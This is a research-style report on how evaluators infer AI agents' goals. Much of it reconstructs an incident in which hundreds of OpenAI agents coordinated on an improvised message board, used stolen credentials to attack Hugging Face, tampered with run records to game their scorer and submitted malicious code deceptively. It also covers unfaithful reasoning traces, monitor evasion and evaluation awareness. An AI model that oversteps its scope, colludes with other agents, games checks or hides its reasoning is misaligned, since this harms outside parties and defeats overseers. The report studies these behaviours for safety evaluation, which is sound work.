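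Evaluators can rely less on knowing what a model believed if they state limits as instructions rather than facts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. A model that is told it has no access and then gets online can conclude that it has reached a copy. An instruction applies whether the internet is real or simulated, so an agent that understands it and goes online anyway has crossed a boundary whichever it believes.

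## The Hugging Face incident and the motives of cooperating agents

False beliefs about the target could explain at least part of what the agents did in the incidents at AISI and Anthropic. Such beliefs explain much less of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because agents wrote in their reasoning that the company was outside their task. Hundreds of agents also worked together, so an agent's next step often came from another agent rather than from its prompt.

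*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI research organisations. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on the same day, 26 August. The three investigators and OpenAI agree on most of the events but disagree about what the agents were trying to achieve.

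### A benchmark with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag. The agents were told that they could use only that vulnerability and would fail if they got the flag another way. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are impossible under this rule. They did not intend this; it is often hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is enough to break into a program.

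OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, that none of its models had ever solved. That share is lower than the estimated share of impossible tasks, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and so gave credit to agents that had obtained it without solving the task as intended. The estimate may also be too high.

Of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. If that figure refers to distinct tasks, the agents discussed at most 213 in all, including at most 15 of the 700 that some model had solved. This comparison resembles the solvable-version control for propensity tests, and it suggests that agents looked for other routes because they were stuck. But a stuck agent may also run for days, which gives it more time to come across the others than an agent that solves its task and stops. In line with this,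 OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. Comparing agents on solvable and unsolvable tasks after the same number of tokens would help to separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of running longer.

The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so nothing they did afterwards could improve their scores. As in the UK incident, their actions would have served the objective only if their mistaken belief had been true.

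### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 95 per cent of those that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal server the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

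On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to read data from the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent gained deeper access. About 700 agents joined the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs, apparently to fool the scorer rather than human reviewers.

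OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board of this kind on 6 July, as a side effect of rebuilding the server. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet know that the board existed. Within two days, agents had built another by a different method. This does not meet the third condition of the working test, finding a new route after a block, because these were new agents that had no memory of the old board and had not been blocked themselves. The rebuilding is better evidence of a tendency in the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed.

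### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which concerned the models involved, their prompts, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, the collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the starting date. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

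Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of intrusion, but these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The final set contained over 90 per cent. OpenAI assembled most of that set by searching for agents that had contact with the message board, so it supports conclusions about what agents did after finding the board, but few about the tens of thousands that never found it.

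The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. This meant they could not edit a transcript and replay it, a test that AISI and Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, so all their evidence about the model's motives comes from what the agents happened to do and write. They also relied on AI systems to read most of the material, and those systems made mistakes.

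OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work but no other payment, and it could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

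### Answers or the scorer

In July, the usual explanation was that the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report gives the same motive, stating that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

Cotra and her co-authors conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no valid solution. They knew how to produce the flags but not how to make them look legitimate. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer made its decisions.

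To check this, the investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
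| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to these labels, at least 86 of the 100 agents gave both of the top two reasons, so the dispute is mostly about which mattered more. The system labelled the scorer as the main motive for around 60 per cent of agents, and solutions or other runs for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and they suspect that many agents in the smaller group wanted the records for clues about the scorer. OpenAI partly agrees. Its summary of the incident describes agents that kept attacking because of the scorer days after they had found the correct flag.

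The causal test of intention proposed by Ward and colleagues could settle whether the agents were after solutions or trying to satisfy the scorer. Evaluators would give some agents the scorer's code and others the records of earlier runs, and see which group lost interest in Hugging Face. If the agents were after solutions, evaluators could prevent similar incidents by keeping solutions out of reach. If they were trying to satisfy the scorer, a clear explanation of how it worked might have ended the search, although the agents would also have learned that any correct flag would pass.

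Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent, which became a leading coordinator, noted that another had already searched a relevant dataset and found nothing, but still hoped that other runs might contain something new. Two thirds of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any purpose. That fits instrumental convergence, which OpenAI had raised in 2024 when o1-preview took over an administrative interface. It also fits a simpler habit of exploring whatever they could access.

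### Knowing the limit and crossing it

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered the attack an intended part of its task, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages count against Fortune's suggestion that the agents may not have thought they were cheating.

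A few agents held back from some actions. One came across malicious datasets that another agent had probably uploaded to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. A second kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete the company's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for consent. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent dropped the idea. These agents were cautious about contacting a stranger, but the email would have come from a system that agents had already broken into. Mythos 5 had shown no such caution in the UK incident, when it wrote to developers under invented names.

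The agent that declined shows that neither the model nor the situation made participation inevitable, but one clear refusal is not enough to estimate how often agents would refuse. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The setting probably had a large influence on the agents' behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure outside the task while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of a public product. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and the comparison changed both the scaffold and the instructions. The instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds,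 so the test may have measured the effect of a rule that the agents in July did not have.

### Why the agents helped one another

An agent that cared only about its own score had some reason to cooperate, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. But it would have done better by leaving the work to others. Wijk and colleagues saw no such free-riding, though agents preferred work that also helped with their own tasks. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer benefit them.

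Other agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. A simple rule shows how much these sacrifices reveal. Suppose an agent volunteers whenever

w × B > r × q

where q is its chance of passing its own task if it does not volunteer, r is the chance that the experiment destroys the run, B is the number of other agents it expects to help, and w is the weight it gives to another agent's success compared with its own. If the experiment has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the run and would help ten agents, an agent with an even chance of passing volunteers only if w is above 0.045. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing volunteers if w is above 0.0018, which is hardly any concern for others at all.

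Most of the volunteers described in detail had little to lose. Coordinating agents told recruiters to look for agents near the end of their budgets, and many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run after others urged it to, but it too believed it was disqualified and reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that first proposed experiments on the scorer cancelled its own after estimating a risk of more than 20 per cent to its task and a benefit in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The agents therefore seem to have given some weight to one another's success, but none of these cases shows an agent giving up a good chance of succeeding itself.

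Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One volunteer wrote "We should obey collective", and OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that others passed on to them. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the table joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Agents also often ignored requests to pause, which they would probably have obeyed if they had treated every message as an order. Evaluators could measure the effect of such requests by posting the same discovery on two message boards and adding a request to join the attack to only one of them.

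There is better evidence that the agents had a trained habit of cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool. Its review found rare cases in which agents had improvised their own channels during training, and training had then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A habit of cooperation would explain why agents responded so excitedly to the message board and helped with tasks that were not their own. It may also be the source of a positive w. It doesn't explain why they cooperated on an attack. The evidence for the habit also comes only from OpenAI, since METR did not study training.

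Imitation is the hardest explanation to test. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. Participation had been at about 20 per cent until one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The chance that another agent joins in a given hour can be written as

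h = a + b × J

where J is the share of agents already taking part, b is the influence of their example, and a is the attraction of the attack itself. The news of the breakthrough raised a for everyone at the same time as J was rising, so one attack on one message board cannot show which of the two drew the agents in. To separate them, evaluators could give several isolated groups the same news and show each group a different level of participation.

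The agents could also have behaved alike without copying one another, because nearly all of them ran on the same model. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Several hours after that, a third looked at an existing mailbox and copied it. A record showing only that mailboxes became common would not distinguish copying from independent invention.

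For the same reason, the 533 agents' decisions were not independent. Under the formula for effective sample size used for the UK incident, a correlation of 0.05 between agents on one message board would make them equivalent to about 19 independent agents. The figure of over 90 per cent describes this group well but is a poor basis for predicting another group's behaviour.

### Whose subgoal it was

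The search for Hugging Face credentials shows that a subgoal can be hard to attribute. The agent that started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. A second agent took up the search, probably at the request of a third, and found credentials a day later. No human had suggested the search, so the group as a whole meets the first condition of the working test, that nobody supplied the subgoal, but the agent that found the credentials does not, because other agents had supplied its subgoal.

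That agent may still have adopted the subgoal as its own. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent by itself, because only its designer would adapt it to a new purpose. An agent that was assigned its task resembles the thermostat if it carries on even when its work no longer serves a purpose. Evaluators could test for this by withdrawing the assignment in some runs and making the work useless in others.

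| What drives the agent | Assignment withdrawn, work still useful | Assignment stands, work now useless |
|---|---|---|
| It has adopted the subgoal as a means to its objective | Continues | Stops |
| It follows assignments | Stops | Continues |
| It acts from habit, or values the subgoal for its own sake | Continues | Continues |
| It helps only when asked and when the work is useful | Stops | Stops |

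One episode comes close to the first test. A team of agents had made one member responsible for a file they needed to try to fool the scorer. The file disappeared, and that agent did not respond. A teammate hesitated because the team's rule allowed only one agent to change the file. It then announced a countdown and restored the file after nobody objected. Nobody had assigned it this job, so it seems to have acted because the team still needed the file.

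In another episode, a coordinating agent asked others to find out whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the ExploitGym targets. They found no connection, which made the attack useless, and the coordinator appeared to lose interest in it. That is how an agent should behave under the fourth condition, but the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

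After many agents stopped on 12 July, some of the others returned to OpenAI's own server and gained administrator access. Wijk and colleagues do not know whether the agents used this access during the study period. Agents had earlier planned to use control of the server to replace their targets with easier ones, so the access could still have served their tasks. If they had sought it after abandoning that plan, it would seem more likely that they valued access for its own sake.

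Stopping the agent that first thought of a subgoal may not stop other agents from pursuing it. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor assigned parts of the work to many other agents, some of which delegated it again. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this successor.

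## What reasoning traces and model internals reveal about an agent's goals

Most claims about why agents attacked Hugging Face, or why Mythos 5 treated a real developer as a "persona", come from reading transcripts. A transcript records the agent's actions and usually its stated reasons for them. But readers have to decide which passages are evidence of a motive, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the actions. Some researchers therefore also look for goals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

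### How evaluators code transcripts

To count behaviours across many runs, evaluators first write definitions of the categories they want and then label each run or passage. This is called coding. A program can apply the simplest categories. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tests of agents by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. For the cybersecurity part, the participants ran two unnamed open models, E and F, ten times on each challenge in Cybench and in an easier collection called Intercode. They counted an action as repetitive if the agent made the same tool call with identical arguments at least three times in a row. They also measured how similar each passage of reasoning was to the one before, using the Jaccard index:

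J = (words in both passages) / (words in either passage)

Reasoning counted as stagnant when the value was above 0.75. Stagnant reasoning occurred in 55.3 per cent of model E's runs and 3.6 per cent of model F's, and repetitive actions occurred in 28.9 and 12.4 per cent, respectively.

These counts change how one would interpret the length of a run. Model E used up its token budget in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, whereas model F usually gave up long before that. But much of model E's apparently greater commitment to finding the flag was repetition, and doubling its budget hardly improved its success rate. In one run, the agent wrote at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system didn't respond, and repeated this at turn 72. An evaluator who measured persistence by the number of turns would have counted these attempts to stop as persistence.

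Other categories require judgement. Hallucination, which the exercise defined as incorrect, misleading or unjustified information, appeared in 94.7 per cent of failed runs but also in 47.8 per cent of successful ones, so the category probably includes guesses that the agent tested and dropped, which are a normal part of solving a problem. "Giving up" is also ambiguous, because an agent that gives up on a faulty task may have judged the situation correctly. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 per cent of model E's. In one challenge, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt named the wrong file.

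Definitions matter even more when the category is a motive. Wijk and colleagues used a model to find agents that were interested in tampering with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. Under a narrow reading of the category, it identified at least 20 per cent of agents. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50 per cent. Neither figure is wrong, but they give very different impressions of how common the motive was.

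### Human readers and model judges

The joint exercise also tested how well models can judge agents. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as fraud, and some were harmless but exposed the agent to a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website. Others were vague or risky enough that a careful agent would ask first. Human readers and two model judges assessed the whole record of each attempt, including the reasoning, and chose from a list of outcomes, each of which counted as a pass or a fail.

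The larger judge disagreed with the human readers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller judge on 23 to 41 per cent. Seah and colleagues left out tasks that the human readers could not assess, so these rates apply only to the clearer cases. The judges were usually more lenient than the human readers. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human readers marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it. One judge wrote that the agent had begun the harmful task but still labelled the outcome an outright refusal. In a cyber range, a judge like this might count an agent as restrained for writing that a machine was out of scope, even though the agent had already attacked that machine.

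Evaluators can't correct for this by making every verdict a little stricter. In Mandarin, both judges were already stricter than the human readers. In Farsi, the smaller judge was mostly too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about leaks of sensitive information.

The human labels are not an answer key either. Readers sometimes saw harm where others saw none in the same record, and some chose pass or fail in cases that others would have marked as impossible to assess. Evaluators therefore need to have at least two people label the same runs and check how far they agree. Since two readers who guessed would also agree some of the time, a common measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

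κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person passes 35 per cent of runs, a judge passes 45 per cent, and they agree on 75 per cent. They would agree on 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.515 of the runs by chance, so κ is 0.235 / 0.485, or 0.48. Agreement on 75 per cent of runs is therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

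When a behaviour is rare, most of the runs a judge flags can also be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain deliberate concealment, a judge that detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be wrong. People can find the real cases by reading all 67 flagged runs, but to estimate how many the judge missed, they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

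### METR's scales for overreach and deceptiveness

METR uses two scales, overreach and deceptiveness, to compare incidents that differ in almost every technical detail. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or acquiring resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or erasing records.

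METR developed the scoring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's ongoing catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception.

Separate scales are useful because an agent can go far out of bounds openly, or stay within bounds and lie about its results. But the definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", so evaluators must decide what the agent knew before they can score it. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package on the real internet, it crossed the same boundary whether or not it thought the internet was simulated. A reader who accepts its stated belief would score it low for overreach, and one who suspects motivated reasoning would score it high,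 even though they agree about what it did. Evaluators could avoid this disagreement by scoring which boundary the agent crossed separately from the evidence of what it knew.

The catalogue also cannot provide a rate per run, because the number of runs without an incident is unknown. The 25 cases are 57 per cent of the incidents METR collected. Concealment may make an incident more likely to enter the catalogue, because it attracts attention, or less likely, because nobody notices the incident.

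From these incidents and other evidence, METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. These findings suggest that the assigned task, or its score, explains more of the known incidents than an independent interest in power does. They are weaker evidence about aims an agent would have no occasion to reveal while working on a task.

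### Errors by the AI analysts at OpenAI

These difficulties grow with scale, as the investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 12 behaviours, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or helping other agents, these agents searched every transcript, listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, and wrote summaries. They produced well over a thousand pages.

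The investigators caught several errors. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model that sorted messages by purpose could not reliably distinguish plans to tamper with transcripts from plans to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.

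More subtly, the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the submission. Both analysts had the facts but gave weight to the agents' own justification.

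Deliberate deception is also possible. Some of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no analyst lying, but they were not confident they would have detected it. Agents had also altered tool results in at least 96 transcripts, apparently always as small tests. An early search for deception missed all of these alterations, and the later search that found them still missed others.

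The investigators could check some of the analysts' work against known facts, but there are no such facts for checking motives. For example, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an analyst built a method to estimate them. When the investigators hid times they already knew and had the method predict them, the median error across about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds.

The investigation's finding that agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer therefore deserves less confidence than its timeline. The finding rests on an AI system's labels, which put about 60 agents in that group and about 30 in a group interested in solutions or other agents' runs. If the system wrongly put 16 of those 90 agents in the larger group, the true split would be 44 to 46. That would be an error rate of 18 per cent. In most of the range reported for the joint exercise, AI judges disagreed with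 people at least that often, though they were different models doing a different task. The investigators suspect that the system instead put too few agents in the scorer group, which would strengthen their conclusion. Two people could check this by labelling a random 50 of these agents without knowing the AI's answers.

### Whether a trace gives the cause of an action

A reasoning trace shows only what the agent wrote, however well an evaluator reads it. The trace has some influence on the agent's next action because it is part of the model's input. But other parts of the prompt and the model's training also influence the action, and the trace may omit them. Researchers call a trace faithful if it includes what caused the model's output.

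In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces mention what influenced a model's answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful trace would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw in less than 2 per cent of its traces.

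These results don't transfer directly to a cyber range. A model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but an attack of several hundred steps requires long reasoning. From information about the architecture of the companies' most capable models, METR concluded that they could not do long reasoning in which each step depends on the last without writing it out. It therefore expects monitoring of reasoning to work on hard tasks. A METR researcher played the part of a model to test Anthropic's internal monitoring and defeated it with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

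METR's argument is more convincing for plans than for motives. An agent that has to find a password, remember where it found it and try it on another machine needs to write down most of this, but not why it wants access to that machine. A trace may therefore record an agent's subgoals well and still leave out its reason for pursuing them.

Evaluators could measure how often reasoning traces omit a cause by changing one cause at a time. Suppose that agents attack an out-of-scope system in 5 of 100 runs with a neutral prompt, and in 30 of 100 when evaluators add a sentence saying that earlier attempts failed. If the added sentence never prevents an attack, it accounts for about 25 of the 30 attacks. If only six of the traces from those 30 attacks mention the earlier failures, at least 19 attacks had a cause that the agent did not write down.

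Researchers can test whether the written reasoning affects the action by editing the trace and replaying the run. The incidents of 2026 gave mixed results. Anthropic's research model always stopped once its reasoning contained a statement that the situation was real, whereas Mythos 5 continued its attack in the UK incident after researchers had added 16 such statements to its notes.

The traces from the Hugging Face incident seem unusually candid. Agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search for attempts to disguise their reasoning from the scorer found none. This is surprising, because many of them were trying hard to make their actions look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the traces were so candid, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their reasoning, since developers who never reward or penalise a model for what it writes there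 are less likely to teach it to hide anything.

Traces may become less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. METR's more optimistic assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, before Astra's release, so its findings may not hold for newer models. Reduced monitorability also makes models harder to compare, because fewer admissions of wrongdoing in Astra's traces than in Sol's could mean that Astra behaved better or that its reasoning is harder to interpret.

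### A grid-world agent with a known best move

Reading goals from a model's activations could avoid relying on what the model writes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose parameters are public. It received a complete map of a square grid as text and moved up, down, left or right until it reached a goal square or ran out of steps. The task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best moves at every step, which they did with a standard search algorithm.

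The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and had six densities of walls. The agent chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the agent responded to the structure of the task rather than to familiar-looking layouts, though a model following a simple rule such as "move towards the goal" could also do equally well on all the versions.

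Another set of grids comes close to testing the fourth condition of the working test, that an agent drops a subgoal once it is useless. In one version, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third version, one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, and the agent picked it up 67.3 per cent of the time.

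With the door gone, the agent usually left the key alone, as an agent pursuing only the goal square would. But it wasted moves going towards the key and preferred the route that passed one, which suggests that something else also influenced it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a familiar script was competing with the assigned goal. A range agent that collects administrator passwords it doesn't need may be following a similar script, since passwords usually matter in stories and exercises about hacking.

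### What the probes recovered

The researchers trained probes to find out what the model had represented internally. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations while the model processes many examples, train the probe on some of these activations labelled with the correct answers, and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that fact.

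Arghal and colleagues gave their probe the coordinates of one square and the activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. The probe predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They repeated this for every square to draw the map that the activations seemed to contain, which they called a cognitive map. A probe with an extra layer of computation identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe identified 39.1 per cent. Either the activations held the information in a form too complicated for the linear probe to read fully, or the more powerful probe computed some of it itself.

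The recovered maps were blurred. The probe nearly always labelled the true goal square as the goal, but it also gave that label to several neighbouring squares. Its best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was still less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

To test whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its own imprecise map, the researchers calculated the best moves on the recovered map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

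| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid (%) | Moves that were best on the recovered map (%) | Mistakes that were best moves on the recovered map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistakes would have been good moves if the recovered map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That distinction would be useful in a cyber range, where an agent that attacks the wrong machine may have lost track of the network or be pursuing a different goal.

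The figure needs a baseline, however. The agent has only four possible moves, and at least one is always a best move, so a map with the agent and goal in random places would also make some of the mistakes look correct. The recovered map also predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and goal, the maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but this makes more moves count as correct whatever the agent believes.

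### How reasoning changed the picture

The probe recovered less information about the grid from the model's activations after the model had reasoned. Its accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, and it became worse at locating both the agent and the goal.

A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves together. The best version predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using those from afterwards. The activations from before reasoning worked better for sequences of five or more moves, but they predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time. However, moves towards a goal tend to repeat, so a probe that had learned only that the agent often continues in the same direction would probably do much better than random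 guessing.

Arghal and colleagues interpret the shift as a reorganisation, in which reasoning turns a broad picture of the grid and a rough plan into a decision about the next step. Alternatively, the model may no longer need the plan in its activations at that point because it has just written the plan down and can reread it. If so, an evaluator who probed a range agent only at the moment of action might find no trace of a long-term goal even if the agent had one. She would have to probe at several points in the run and compare the activations with the written reasoning.

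### Why finding information does not prove that the model uses it

The prompt told the model where the goal square was, so a probe that recovers the square's position shows that the model retained this information, but not that it had a goal of its own. In a cyber range, a probe could probably also recover the name of the target database from the activations of a model that had refused the task.

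Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a model uses some information, by changing that information inside the model and observing its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues took activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied them into the original run. If the model had used the information at that point, it should have moved as though the grid had changed. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. Patching affected the agent's choice only when the researchers changed every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer.

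Those two exceptions are weak evidence, because replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is almost the same as showing it another grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer is almost the same as replacing the answer. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the information the probes found affects the model's decision. The model may store the same information in many places, so that changing one has no effect, or the probes may have found a copy that the decision doesn't use.

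A cyber range would add a further difficulty, because an agent discovers the network gradually and must remember what it has tried. The researchers also tried grids that were hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its path and going back into known dead ends, and so did the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. The researchers therefore left these grids out of the study, so its results come from one small model on grids it could see completely.

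Evaluators could still adapt the method to a range agent whose parameters they can access. They might build a network where the database could be on either of two machines and, in some runs, leave a record that points to the wrong one. A probe for the agent's belief should match the record, not the real location. If copying the relevant activations from one run into another also sent the agent to the other machine, evaluators would know the belief guided its search. To identify a goal, they would have to do the same for what the agent wanted from that machine, which is harder because nobody can write down the correct labels in advance.

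### Internal signs of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a more practical target for probes, since much of it doesn't seem to appear in reasoning traces. In the joint exercise, readers of the English records found at least seven attempts in which an agent appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. The actual number could be higher, because models such as Mythos 5 don't always write down what they suspect.

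The main problem is again how to label the training data. If researchers train a probe on runs where the model wrote that it was being tested, the probe may learn to predict the writing and miss the runs they are looking for, where the model recognised the test without saying so. If they train it on a mixture of real and staged tasks, it may learn to recognise features of staged tasks that the model itself never interpreted as signs of a test. Even if accurate, such a probe would only identify whether a task was staged, which evaluators already know.

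Intervening on a model's internals gives better evidence. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic identified internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppressed some of them while the model took alignment tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour, although suppressing a pattern can also disturb other things the model is doing.

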